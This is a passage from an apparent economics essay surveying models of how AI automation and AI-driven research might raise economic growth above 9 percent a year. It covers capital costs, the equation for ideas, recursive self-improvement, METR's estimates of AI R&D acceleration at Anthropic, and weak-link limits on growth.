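The same formula gives 9 percent growth at a much higher cost, about $84,000 per worker at 20 percent saving, but it ignores depreciation. If AI hardware loses a quarter of its value each year and other capital loses 5 percent, growth with $15,000 workers drops from 30 percent to between 11 and 13 percent, depending on how the economy divides its investment. The cost threshold for 9 percent growth falls to between $17,000 and $19,000. Erdil and Besiroglu calculate in a footnote that doubling the saving rate to 40 percent would offset depreciation of 30 percent a year. They also show that investment delays of about three years would cut growth from 30 percent to about 19 percent.

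The formula also lets cheap workers replace expensive equipment almost without limit. In 2019 each American worker had about $390,000 of capital and produced about $111,000 a year. In the economy that grows at 30 percent, each AI worker has only about $6,400 of other capital and produces about $32,000. That might be enough for an AI that drafts contracts, but not for one that makes steel. If every AI worker needed as much equipment as an American worker has now, an economy with a 20 percent saving rate would grow at 5.5 percent before depreciation and close to zero after it, even though each AI worker cost only $15,000.

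The Foundation for American Innovation's essay makes a related objection using the example of Qatar, where the supply of migrant workers is almost unlimited and one more adds very little to output. The objection is a good one if the amount of equipment is fixed, but an automated economy could build more equipment too, so growth would depend on how quickly equipment can reproduce itself. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1* (2026), an analysis on LessWrong, keeps each industry's equipment per unit of output at its present level and still finds that a fully automated economy could double about every two years at moderate rates of saving. That growth comes from shifting production toward heavy industry and running the machines for longer hours.

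Erdil and Besiroglu's estimate does not include robots, though they mention that an industrial robot for jobs such as spot welding costs around $100,000. Adding that cost to every AI worker would reduce growth to about 7 percent before depreciation. But a robot can work 8,760 hours a year and a person works about 2,000, so one robot might replace more than four people. Robots would then cost $23,000 per worker replaced, and growth would be about 16 percent before depreciation.

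### Profitable machines and fast growth

Firms would start replacing people long before machines were cheap enough for 9 percent growth. Trammell and Korinek derive when a machine worker becomes worth building. With Erdil and Besiroglu's figures for the United States, the machine must cost less than about $900,000. At that price it saves about $78,000 a year in pay, a return of 8.6 percent, which is what other capital earns before depreciation. If the machine loses a quarter of its value each year, the break-even price is about $270,000.

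At a wide range of prices between these and the ones that would sustain 9 percent growth, replacing a worker with a machine is profitable, but an economy of such machines would grow slowly. Trammell and Korinek also point out that automation can become profitable even if machines don't get cheaper. As long as ordinary technological progress keeps raising wages, a machine that can do a person's job will eventually cost less than the person. They conclude that a period of rapid growth is likely at some point, even if nothing in current data suggests it is close.

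Some arguments for fast growth begin with the profit on a single machine. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1* values a robot's work at $30 an hour, or about $260,000 a year if it runs almost nonstop. At that rate, a $30,000 robot would pay for itself in six weeks. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes a robot that returns 200 percent a year and pays for itself in under six months. It infers that the number of robots could double within months.

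Returns like these would attract heavy investment, but they apply to the first robots, which compete with people at today's wages. As robots multiply, the price of their work falls. In Erdil and Besiroglu's 30 percent economy, an AI worker earns about $23,000 a year, less than a third of what the average American worker earned in 2019. That is still a yearly return of about 150 percent on a $15,000 investment. The economy grows at only 30 percent because it reinvests a fifth of its income and consumes the rest.

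For coding tasks that AI can already do, Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy* (2025) estimates that work that takes an engineer an hour, at $50 to $100, cost $1 to $10 with OpenAI's GPT-5. It also estimates that OpenAI could run the equivalent of about 7 million human workers, with a 90 percent range from 400,000 to 300 million. This second figure comes from comparing the amount of text the models produce with the amount a person would think through in a day, or the amount a model needs to do a person's day of programming.

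Dividing OpenAI's computing power by the brain's gives only about 100,000 workers. The two methods differ by a factor of about 70, and the cost per worker is about as uncertain. Since a tenfold change in cost changes growth fivefold in Erdil and Besiroglu's formula, nobody can tell from present data whether an automated economy would grow by more than 9 percent a year. The evidence on coding suggests that the comparison with the brain may overstate the cost of some office work, but it is of little use for estimating the cost of jobs that need a body.

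### Other routes to a high growth rate

A model can also produce fast growth if it assumes high saving. In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) simulate an economy in which the share of tasks that only people can do falls to zero. This happens within 20 years in their baseline AGI scenario and within five in an aggressive one. Growth then settles at 18 percent a year, compared with about 2 percent in their scenario without AGI.

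After full automation their model is Y = aK with a = 0.5, so two units of capital produce one unit of output a year. Capital loses 10 percent of its value annually. A representative household decides how much to save by comparing consumption now with consumption later, and growth is

growth = (a − ρ − δ)/η = (0.5 − 0.04 − 0.1)/2 = 18 percent

Here ρ measures the household's impatience and η its dislike of uneven consumption over time. Capital earns 40 percent a year after depreciation, so the household saves 56 percent of output. If it saved 25 percent, the same fully automated economy would grow at 2.5 percent. For growth of 9 percent, it would have to save 38 percent. The productivity of capital is also a standard value for this kind of model, and Korinek and Suh did not derive it from the prices of chips or robots.

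It is hard to know whether people would save that much. Trammell and Korinek note that people who live mainly on income from capital now save a larger share of their income than people who live on wages, so automation could raise saving by moving income toward capital owners. But if retired people own most of the capital, they may prefer to spend the returns.

In Hanson's *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* (2001), growth accelerates because computer prices fall. The model has ordinary computers, which help people work, and intelligent machines, which replace them. Computer prices halve every two years, and general technology improves by 1 percent a year. At first intelligent machines are too expensive to build, and the economy grows at 4.3 percent a year. When they become cheap enough to do human jobs, growth rises to an instantaneous rate of 45 percent, equal to 57 percent over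 a full year, and output doubles every 18 months. If some jobs can still be done only by humans, output doubles every 27 months.

Hanson called these estimates conservative because the model includes diminishing returns and takes the pace of technology as given. But the model also assumes that capital never wears out and that new machines are ready at once, which make its growth estimates higher. The results depend mostly on how fast computer prices fall. With flat prices, Hanson's formula gives growth of about 4.3 percent a year even after machines take over human jobs. Growth reaches 9 percent if prices fall by about 4 percent a year, far slower than they have fallen historically. However, the relevant price would have to include robots and whatever else the machines need, and it might not follow the price of chips.

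Restrepo (2025), in *We Wont be Missed*, takes the growth of computing power as given and asks what follows for the economy. AGI in this model means that enough computation can do any valuable work, with computers controlling machinery for physical jobs. Restrepo distinguishes bottleneck work, which has to expand if the economy is to keep growing, from accessory work, which doesn't. Producing energy is probably a bottleneck and fine dining probably isn't. With enough computing power, the economy automates all the bottleneck work, and output approaches

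Y = A × (Q + human labor)

where Q is total computing power, A converts it into output, and human labor is measured by the computation it would take to replace it. Before AGI, people and computers multiply each other's output, so a shortage of either holds back the whole. Afterwards they simply add up. As Q grows, the human part becomes a negligible share, and the economy grows at the same rate as computing power.

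According to figures Restrepo cites, the world's computing power rose a thousandfold between 1980 and 2007, or about 29 percent a year. But economic growth approaches the growth rate of computing power only gradually. Suppose computing power grows 30 percent a year and initially contributes 1 percent of output. It then adds 0.3 percentage points to annual economic growth at first, and 9 percentage points after about 14 years.

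Computing power has also grown this fast while taking up only a small part of the economy's resources. Trammell and Korinek put American spending on information-processing equipment at less than 2 percent of GDP. When computing, together with the energy and machinery it controls, accounts for nearly all output, it can grow no faster than the economy can build it, and the cost of machines and the rate of saving again determine growth. Restrepo explains why human labor would stop holding growth back, but his result doesn't determine whether growth would be 5 percent or 30 percent.

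### A hundred million extra workers

Tom Cunningham, an economist who has worked at OpenAI, describes the same mechanism in a 2026 draft, *Taking AGI Literally*. Cunningham imagines 100 million AGIs, about the number of H100-equivalent chips likely to exist in 2030. Each can do everything a person can, including physical work through a robot. All work in the United States, and their number doubles every year. Cunningham estimates that each doubling of the workforce would raise GDP by a third.

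The estimate is too low for a true doubling of labor. Cunningham assumes that labor's share of income is two thirds, so doubling labor with the same capital raises output by 59 percent (2^(2/3) ≈ 1.59). However, the total workforce doesn't double in the early years, because it also includes about 165 million people. The table counts both the machines and the people.

| Year | AGI workers | All workers | Rise in workers | Rise in output, capital fixed |
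|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 million | 265 million | 61% | 37% |
| 1 | 200 million | 365 million | 38% | 24% |
| 2 | 400 million | 565 million | 55% | 34% |
| 3 | 800 million | 965 million | 71% | 43% |
| 4 | 1.6 billion | 1.77 billion | 83% | 50% |

The two errors partly cancel, and growth is far above 9 percent every year. At $15,000 each, the first 100 million AGIs would cost $1.5 trillion, about 5 percent of American GDP in 2024, so the country could afford them.

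Equipment is a bigger problem, because by year 4 almost eleven times as many workers share the same buildings, vehicles and machine tools. Cunningham expects capital to catch up because higher output pays for more of it, and it does in the Solow model. If the economy starts with a capital-output ratio of three, invests 25 percent of its output and loses 5 percent of its capital a year, growth would reach about 66 percent in year 5. But this result again assumes that workers can produce a great deal with very little equipment each.

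The number of AGIs is more plausible. Trammell and Korinek calculate that the Nvidia chips in use in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers if AI software were as capable and efficient as the brain. They also calculate that this capacity has doubled about every ten months. At that pace, the chips in use could run 100 million before the end of 2028. Epoch AI points out that the few million AI workers OpenAI could run in 2025 would have been too few for explosive growth even if they could have done every job, because the world's workforce is hundreds of times larger.

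Cunningham replies to several objections. The argument doesn't require AGIs to be cleverer than people, since it only adds workers of ordinary ability. If some jobs remain out of reach, then AGI, on this definition, doesn't exist. Cunningham also considers slow adoption. If the economy's potential output doubles every year, but actual output closes only 3.5 percent of the gap between them each year, actual output grows by 3.5 percent in the first year, 10 percent in the second and 21 percent in the third. This answers the objection only if potential output keeps doubling while actual output lags behind. But the investment that builds new AGIs has to come out of actual output, so slow adoption would also slow the doubling.

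Erdil and Besiroglu raise a different difficulty, which is that AI workers might not consume anything. Doubling a country's population would roughly double its GDP, mostly because twice as many people would consume the same things. Without new consumers, all the extra output would have to go to the existing population, who may want better goods rather than more of them. Erdil and Besiroglu's own answer is that raising everyone to the living standard of a country's richest residents would multiply its GDP many times over without any new technology.

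### Steady growth and acceleration

In the Y = aK model, growth is constant if a is constant. An economy that reaches 9 percent growth this way stays at that rate rather than accelerating toward a singularity, because doubling its machines only doubles its output. Korinek and Suh's 18 percent and Hanson's 45 percent are also steady rates. Restrepo finds no singularity even when AGI also does scientific research.

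The Foundation for American Innovation's essay objects that even the steady growth depends on the exponent on capital being exactly 1. If the exponent is slightly lower, diminishing returns set in and growth eventually fades, which is why economists usually treat Y = aK as a toy model. The objection is right about the distant future, but growth can fade very slowly. With an exponent of 0.95 and no depreciation, an economy that starts at 30 percent growth still grows at about 20 percent after its capital has increased a thousandfold.

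The margin is much smaller when depreciation is high. In the version of Erdil and Besiroglu's economy that grows at 11 percent after depreciation, growth would fall below 9 percent with an exponent of 0.95 by the time capital had roughly quadrupled.

Land and minerals are the usual reason to expect an exponent below 1, because nobody can manufacture more of them. Korinek and Suh show that if a fixed resource takes a share of output and technology stands still, growth eventually stops even with full automation. In Trammell and Korinek's version, technology keeps improving and growth continues. If land earns 5 percent of income and machines the rest, the long-run growth rate g/(1−α) is g/0.05, or 20 times the rate at which technology improves. Technology that improves by 1.3 percent a year would then support long-run growth of 26 percent a year.

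Growth would take decades to approach its long-run rate, though. If the economy invested 25 percent of output, capital depreciated by 5 percent a year and the capital-output ratio started at three, growth would begin at about 4.5 percent a year and take more than forty years to pass 9 percent.

Growth accelerates if a rises, because each generation of machines then builds the next more quickly. Trammell and Korinek expect a to rise because once labor is no longer scarce, inventors have more reason to improve machines than to make workers more productive. In the illustrative economy with a ratio of three, machines that became 2 percent more productive each year would raise annual growth from 5.3 percent to 9 percent after about 18 years and 19 percent after 50. Output would still be finite at every date, so there would be no mathematical singularity.

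Growth could exceed 9 percent a year if technology improves with experience, so that producing more makes production cheaper. Hanson tested this in a version of the model with parameters that reproduce the familiar 4.3 percent growth of an economy run by people. In this version, growth speeds up sharply when machines take over even a small part of human work. Lowering the exponent on human labor from 0.25 to 0.241 cuts the economy's doubling time from 16 years to 13 months. At 0.24, no steady growth rate exists and growth keeps accelerating. The results are so sensitive to this exponent that the exact numbers are hard to believe, and Hanson relied on the version without learning from experience for the main estimates.

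## Machines that do research

Machines that replace workers would raise growth even if technology kept improving at its usual pace. AGI could also do the research that improves technology, including research that makes AI cheaper and more capable. Growth might then keep accelerating, because better technology would supply more AI researchers to improve it further. However, new ideas tend to get harder to find as technology advances, so whether growth keeps accelerating depends on which effect is stronger.

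### The equation for ideas

Most of the debate uses an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. Leaving out a constant, it is

dA/dt = R^λ × A^(1−β)

A is the level of technology and R is research effort, such as the number of scientists. The exponent λ measures how much extra researchers help. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If it is 0.5, they make progress only 41 percent faster, because some of them duplicate each other's work. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is above 0, the same team achieves smaller percentage improvements as technology advances.

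Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of technology:

g = R^λ / A^β

With human researchers, R grows at some rate n, which depends on how fast countries train and hire scientists. The top of the fraction then grows at the rate λn and the bottom at βg. The growth rate is steady when these are equal, so

g = λn/β

If the research workforce stopped growing, technological progress would gradually slow toward zero.

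In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Nicholas Bloom and three colleagues found that American research effort had risen more than twentyfold since the 1930s, yet technology was not improving any faster. They calculated that the United States must double its research effort about every 13 years just to hold growth steady. The same pattern appears in single industries. Chipmakers need about 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s to keep doubling the number of transistors on a chip every two years.

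In the equation, growth in output per person is proportional to growth in research effort. For output per person to grow 9 percent a year instead of 2 percent, research effort would have to double about every three years instead of every 13. No country could train scientists that fast for long.

### When better technology supplies the researchers

An economy can build AI researchers, or run more of them on the chips it already has. Ord works through the case of a fixed number of chips. Let A now stand for the efficiency of AI software, meaning how much research a given chip can do. The number of AI researchers is the number of chips times A, so R is proportional to A and the equation becomes

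dA/dt = A^λ × A^(1−β) = A^(1+λ−β)

The growth rate is proportional to A^(λ−β), which is the hyperbolic formula with x = λ − β. Each doubling of efficiency doubles the research workforce, which multiplies the growth rate by 2^λ. It also makes the next idea harder to find, which divides the growth rate by 2^β. The table uses illustrative values and assumes the first doubling takes 12 months.

| λ | β | λ/β | Change in growth rate per doubling | Next three doublings |
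|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.2 | 3 | +32% | 9, 7 and 5 months |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 1.2 | +7% | 11.2, 10.4 and 9.7 months |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 1 | none | 12, 12 and 12 months |
| 0.6 | 1.8 | 1/3 | −56% | 28, 63 and 145 months |

Growth accelerates if λ is greater than β, stays exponential if they are equal, and slows if λ is smaller. In that last case growth never stops, but each doubling takes longer than the one before.

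Ord points out that this model describes an explosion in AI labor rather than in intelligence, since A measures only how many equally capable researchers a chip can run. The model is therefore something of a lower bound, because AI researchers could also work on making AI smarter.

### Estimates of λ/β

The ratio λ/β varies widely between fields. Trammell and Korinek cite Bloom and colleagues' estimate of about 1/3 for the economy as a whole. The economists Lorenz Ekerdt and Kai-Jie Wu get about 3/5. They argue that as research employed a larger share of the population, the average researcher became less able, which made ideas look harder to find than they were. Research done by AI would not have this problem, because a company can run many copies of its best model.

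For computer chips, the ratio is about 5, since efficiency has grown five times as fast as the research workforce behind it. This figure is probably too high because it doesn't account for advances in other fields that helped the chip industry.

AI software matters most for the feedback loop, and its ratio is close to the dividing line of 1. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson found that the computation needed for a given AI capability has roughly halved each year, while the number of AI researchers has grown by a little less than a doubling each year, so the ratio is slightly above 1. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) assumes that software efficiency and research effort have both been tripling each year, which gives a ratio of exactly 1.

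The inputs to these estimates are poor. Published figures for the growth in software efficiency range from about 1.5-fold to tenfold a year, and outsiders have almost no data on how AI companies divide their research spending among staff, experiments and AI assistance. A small error in either input can change the predicted result from accelerating growth to fading growth.

Past data also come from human researchers, and machines might differ. Trammell and Korinek suggest that λ could be higher for AI, because extra resources could go into one larger system instead of more separate brains that communicate slowly. Ideas may also get harder to find partly because people can't hold enough existing ideas in mind to combine them, in which case β could be lower for AI.

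Large numbers of AI researchers may also contribute less than expected. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) distinguishes the share of research tasks that AI can do from the amount of research it does per unit of computing power. If only the amount mattered, enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. That is implausible, so more efficient copies of a mediocre researcher may be worth much less than the equation implies.

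### Research across the whole economy

A loop in AI software would not by itself speed up research on batteries, drugs or building materials. Trammell and Korinek consider an economy in which machines do all research but production still depends on people. Higher output pays for more research machines, so research effort grows with technology. With λ/β at 1/3, this feedback fades, and automating research only raises the long-run growth rate of technology from a third of the population growth rate to half of it. If the population grows at 1 percent a year, technology growth rises from 0.33 to 0.5 percent a year.

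Before then, growth could be much faster for a time. The Nvidia chips of early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers, roughly the number of human researchers in the world. Suppose all of these chips were used for research, their capacity kept doubling every ten months, and technology was improving by 1.3 percent a year beforehand. With λ = 1 and β = 3, technology would be improving by 6 percent a year after about two years, fast enough to sustain 9 percent growth in output per person. With λ = 0.3 and β = 0.9, it would take about seven years. The ratio λ/β is 1/3 in both cases, and Bloom and colleagues' data can't be used to tell them apart.

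These assumptions are generous, since the chips have other uses and seven years of such growth would multiply computing capacity more than three hundredfold. But Trammell and Korinek note that even a temporary burst could bring forward the invention of machines that do the remaining work, and those machines would then keep growth high.

Growth can also accelerate without full automation, as Aghion, Jones and Jones showed in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*. In Trammell and Korinek's version of their result, capital has an exponent of α in production and ξ in research. Capital grows in proportion to output, which makes it proportional to A^(1/(1−α)). Substituting this into the equation for ideas, growth is hyperbolic if

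ξ/(1−α) > β

The larger α is, the more capital each idea eventually pays for, and the more resources there are for finding the next one.

If machines do all the research, ξ equals λ, and the condition becomes α > 1 − λ/β. With Bloom and colleagues' value of 1/3 for λ/β, α would have to exceed 2/3, about twice its present value, which would require extensive automation of production. With Ekerdt and Wu's value of 3/5, α would only have to exceed 2/5. But an economy just past the threshold would accelerate very slowly.

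Davidson's 2021 argument concerns an economy in which machines can do all the work, in factories as well as laboratories, so α is 1. Doubling the machines then doubles output even without better technology, and any improvement in technology raises output further. Trammell and Korinek confirm that growth in this case is hyperbolic however large β is, as long as capital contributes to research and no scarce resource holds back output. The increasing difficulty of finding ideas delays the acceleration but doesn't prevent it. This result is much stronger than the one for automated research alone, but it requires robots as well as AI scientists.

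Some theories predict much less growth. In one group of models, an inventor earns profits only until somebody else invents something better. If automated research produced replacements faster and faster, each invention would earn money for less and less time, and firms would have little reason to pay for research. Aghion, Jones and Jones describe a case in which automating part of research slows growth.

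In other theories, many experiments must be done in sequence, so adding researchers only moves growth closer to a ceiling. Better technology might raise that ceiling, but Trammell and Korinek say we can only speculate about how much.

### How an explosion would unfold

If λ exceeds β, the equation for ideas gives an infinite result at a definite date. Real cycles of AI research take time, so Ord expects a less extreme result, even in the most explosive case.

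Progress would begin at the pace of human research. As AI took over more of the work, each research cycle would get shorter and growth would accelerate. Once cycles were about as short as possible, growth would settle at a much faster exponential rate. Eventually progress would level off near some limit, such as the best that silicon chips or neural networks can do. The length of a cycle depends on what the researchers are improving. An AI system might rewrite the software tools around a model in seconds, but a better method of training takes months to develop, and a successor to today's most advanced chipmaking technology could take decades.

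*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) also identifies the length of the development cycle as a limit on acceleration. In its model, companies whose improvements spread to one another could together sustain a self-improvement loop that none could sustain alone.

Ord's argument makes a literal singularity less likely, but it matters little to whether growth would exceed 9 percent. If research ran ten times as fast as it does with human researchers, it would produce a decade of advances every year, even if it never accelerated again.

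The argument also implies that an explosion would be hard to recognize. If AI capability grew by 10 percent in the first month and its monthly growth rate then rose by 10 percentage points every month, capability would stay finite at every date. But after seeing growth of 10, 20 and 30 percent in the first three months, many people would conclude that a singularity was near. Ord concludes that measurements over a short period can be evidence for or against an explosion but can't confirm it or rule it out.

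### Is the loop strong enough?

The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024) that the predicted acceleration needs far stronger evidence than its supporters have offered. He points out that ideas get harder to find, that a single slow step can hold up a whole process, and that physical limits eventually apply. He also notes that exponential growth in computing power has brought only linear gains in tasks such as chess.

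Supporters of the singularity argument can accept that ideas get harder to find, because their equation already represents this with β. But Thorstad's evidence shifts the burden of proof onto anyone who claims λ is larger. The chess example is weaker. Ord explains that chess ratings are on a logarithmic scale, so steady gains in rating points mean the odds of beating a given opponent grow exponentially. Neither scale is obviously the right measure of intelligence.

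The technology writer Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, estimates that AI's self-improvement loop would have to be about 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, let alone run away. Naam still expects AI to progress much faster than nearly any other technology, and admits that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated it.

Cunningham and colleagues, whose model Naam also uses, show how such an estimate works. They call the loop self-sustaining if progress would accelerate even with a constant number of human researchers and chips. This requires that

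(return to research) × (research effort's response to capability) × (capability's response to efficiency) > 1

The calculation uses a return to research, λ/β, of 1 and measures capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one score. In past models, tripling software efficiency appears to have raised the score by about 7 points. For the feedback loop to sustain itself, those 7 points would have to triple research effort, so each point would have to add about 15 percent to research effort.

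The actual figure appears to be lower. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when AI gave engineers little or no measurable help. Anthropic staff later reported that AI made them about four times as productive. Compounded over 16 points, that is a gain of 9 percent per point, a little over half of what the loop requires. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high.

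Technical workers surveyed by METR, which evaluates AI systems, reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. Based on those figures, the loop would have to be about 3.5 to 7 times stronger, which overlaps with Naam's range.

The result depends heavily on the return to research. If software efficiency grows tenfold a year instead of threefold while research effort still triples, the threshold drops from 15 percent to about 7 percent, and the generous estimate of 9 percent exceeds it. However, research effort may also have more than tripled each year. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used to run AI for internal coding had risen a hundredfold in six months.

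The 9 percent is also an average over a period in which AI became far more useful to researchers. Cunningham and colleagues believe the benefit of each additional point is increasing, so they don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration soon.

### Compute, experiments and data

Even a very capable AI researcher has to test its ideas. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 10 percent of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to final training runs, and the rest went to experiments and other research. If progress requires experiments in fixed proportion to ideas, doubling the number of AI researchers without adding chips would achieve little. Attempts to measure how far extra researchers can make up for a shortage of experiments have been inconclusive.

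Computing power may also matter because many software improvements only pay off at large scale. Hans Gundlach and colleagues found faster algorithmic progress in large training runs than in small ones. In an extreme version of this, capability is

C = min(A, T) × T

where T is the computing power used for training. Better algorithms help only until A reaches T. After that, an AI company could invent as many new methods as it liked without any gain until it acquired more chips. Past estimates of software progress come from years when training compute was growing four- to fivefold annually, so they may exaggerate what researchers could achieve with a fixed stock of chips.

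Part of AI training might also improve quickly while the rest doesn't. If two equally expensive processes are both necessary, making one free only halves the total cost. Cunningham and colleagues expect this to produce growth spurts that end when the slower-improving part accounts for most of the cost.

Data could also become a limit. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) lists compute and data among the frictions that could slow the loop. Trammell and Korinek add that some knowledge may come only from economic activity, such as what workers learn while running a factory. If so, even a million AI researchers as capable as Einstein would have to wait for the economy to supply new information.

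AI systems that do research could design better experiments and get more from each chip. They could also help build training data, such as practice tasks with answers that a computer can check. More capable AI earns more money, which pays for more chips and data. This loop takes longer because chips take time to make and AI companies still finance much of their spending from investors rather than sales.

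### How much research AI does now

According to AI companies' own reports of tests in 2026, which Cunningham and colleagues summarize, models generally outperform people who have 8 to 40 hours to work on an optimization problem, but the models solve few complex debugging problems. These results are difficult to put on a common scale, and benchmark questions differ from the problems that come up in training a real model.

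AI has also become better at deciding what research to do. In Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026), Marina Favaro and Jack Clark compared Claude with human researchers on AI research decisions. Claude models released in 2025 beat the humans 50 percent of the time, and Claude Mythos Preview did so 64 percent of the time in April 2026.

Staff from METR, an outside evaluator, spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, interviewing about 15 employees and examining internal data. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that they estimated Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. They were confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain this, and tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the acceleration to AI assistance. They saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further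 acceleration over the next year.

METR's central estimate is that Anthropic is improving its models 1.9 times as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Estimates from other reasonable ways of analyzing the benchmarks range from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from other developers lowers the estimate to 1.4. Outsiders can't check much of the reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

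This finding weakens Naam's September claim that there were no signs of acceleration. It does not show that the loop is self-sustaining. That would require progress to keep accelerating without more staff or chips, and the leading AI companies have been adding both quickly.

Other measures are harder to interpret. Anthropic said in May 2026 that Claude had written 80 percent of the code merged into the company's software. In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Salvaggio (2026) treats this figure with suspicion because the company was about to sell shares to the public. Coding is also only part of research. If it takes up a third of researchers' time, automating all of it speeds up their work by at most 50 percent.

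In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR judged it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research by mid-July. Later, in November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that these capabilities were also getting harder to measure.

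### From better AI to a larger economy

AI could become much better at AI research without becoming equally useful elsewhere. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help to improve AI software, from broad ones, which raise economic output. The research loop can continue even if only the narrow ones improve. Tasks with quick, clear answers, such as making a program run faster, are easiest to automate, so AI could improve quickly at coding and mathematics but slowly at messier work.

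A system could achieve an infinite result on some measures and still have limited abilities. Ord gives the example of the average time a system works before making a mistake. If its accuracy on a set of office tasks reached 100 percent, that time would be infinite, but the system might still be unable to learn a new job.

In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, the podcaster Patel (2026) expects superintelligence by 2030 but agrees with sceptics that current models lack basic learning abilities, which limits their usefulness at work. Supporters of recursive self-improvement reply that narrow progress could remove this obstacle. An AI system searching for better benchmark scores might discover how to learn from a few examples or from experience on the job, and the gains would then spread to other work.

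Companies have so far reported little economic effect from AI. In a survey of more than 5,000 executives that Cunningham and colleagues cite, nine in ten said that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. On average, the executives expected it to raise productivity by 1.4 percent over the next three. Trammell and Korinek caution that weak economic effects today are poor evidence against an explosion that begins in research, because economic data would show little sign of it in advance.

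Noah Smith, the economics blogger who published Naam's essay, doubts that the dispute over an explosion matters much in practice. He expects the AI of 2040 to look godlike even without one. Steady progress in software could also be enough to raise economic growth, by making AI workers cheap. In Erdil and Besiroglu's model, an economy whose AI workers cost $150,000 each grows at 6 percent a year. If software became three times as efficient each year, the same worker would cost about $17,000 after two years, and growth before depreciation would be about 28 percent. But better software would not immediately make a steel mill or a delivery van cheaper to build.

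## Tasks that stay slow

AI workers could draft contracts and plan deliveries at almost no cost, but people or machines would still have to drive the vans and carry the boxes. Economists call a necessary task that improves slowly a weak link, because it limits the output of everything that depends on it. Weak links are the main reason some economists expect growth to stay in single digits for decades even as AI becomes extremely capable.

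The idea is also called the O-ring theory. In 1986 the space shuttle Challenger exploded because cold weather had made its rubber seals, called O-rings, too brittle to work. Better engines or computers would not have saved the shuttle. Conversable Economist (2026), a blog by the managing editor of the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*, recounts how the accident helped inspire the theory, which was developed by Michael Kremer, who also modeled population and technology.

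### How much free tasks add

How much a slow task limits growth depends on how easily other tasks can replace it, which is measured by the elasticity of substitution, σ. If σ is 0.5 and the price of one task halves, buyers use about 41 percent more of it relative to other tasks, so its share of their spending falls. If σ is above 1, its share rises when its price falls.

For an economy with two groups of tasks, the production function with a constant elasticity of substitution is

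Y = [a × X^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−a) × Z^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

X and Z are the amounts of each group that get done, and Y is total output. All three start at 1, and a is the first group's share of costs at the start. When σ is 0.5, the formula simplifies to

1/Y = a/X + (1−a)/Z

Suppose each group accounts for half of costs. The table shows what happens if X grows while Z stays at 1.

| Amount of the fast half (X) | Total output | Fast half's share of spending |
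|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% |
| 2 | 1.33 | 33% |
| 10 | 1.82 | 9% |
| 100 | 1.98 | 1% |
| unlimited | 2 | 0% |

Doing unlimited amounts of the tasks that account for half of costs only doubles output. Similarly, if a journey has two one-hour legs, making one instantaneous only halves the travel time. If the unlimited tasks account for 2 percent of costs, output rises by only 2 percent.

For other elasticities, making a share a of costs free multiplies output by (1/(1−a))^(σ/(1−σ)).

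| Share of costs that becomes free | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.009 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| 33% | 1.19 | 1.5 | 3.4 |
| 50% | 1.35 | 2 | 8 |
| 95% | 3.6 | 20 | 8,000 |

Charles Jones, who devised the equation for ideas, and Tonetti apply this formula to AI in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026). They note that software accounts for about 2 percent of American GDP, so unlimited free software would make the country only about 2 percent richer, or less than 1 percent if σ is 0.3. They also consider AI that does all cognitive work for free. If that work earns half of all labor income, it accounts for a third of GDP, and with σ at 0.3 GDP rises by 19 percent. Conversable Economist reports the same 19 percent from an article Jones published in the summer of 2026, but describes the automated work as half of all inputs, which would give 35 percent under the formula.

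The result is very sensitive to σ. With σ at 0.75, free cognitive work would more than triple output. Jones and Tonetti chose 0.3 because estimates of how easily capital and labor replace each other mostly fall between 0.3 and 0.7. Those estimates include firms' decisions to hand more tasks to machines, so the elasticity between tasks should be lower. But the estimates come from gradual changes in the past. If thinking became free, firms might redesign their work to need less of everything else, for example by building houses in factories that use fewer bricklayers.

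### From a gain to a growth rate

Making some tasks free produces a one-time gain in output, so the effect on annual growth depends on how fast that gain arrives. Suppose the economy would otherwise grow at 2 percent a year. A doubling of output spread evenly over ten years would raise growth to 9.3 percent, but over twenty years it would raise growth to only 5.6 percent, and over thirty years to 4.4 percent. The 19 percent gain from free cognitive work would have to arrive in about two and a half years to raise growth to 9 percent.

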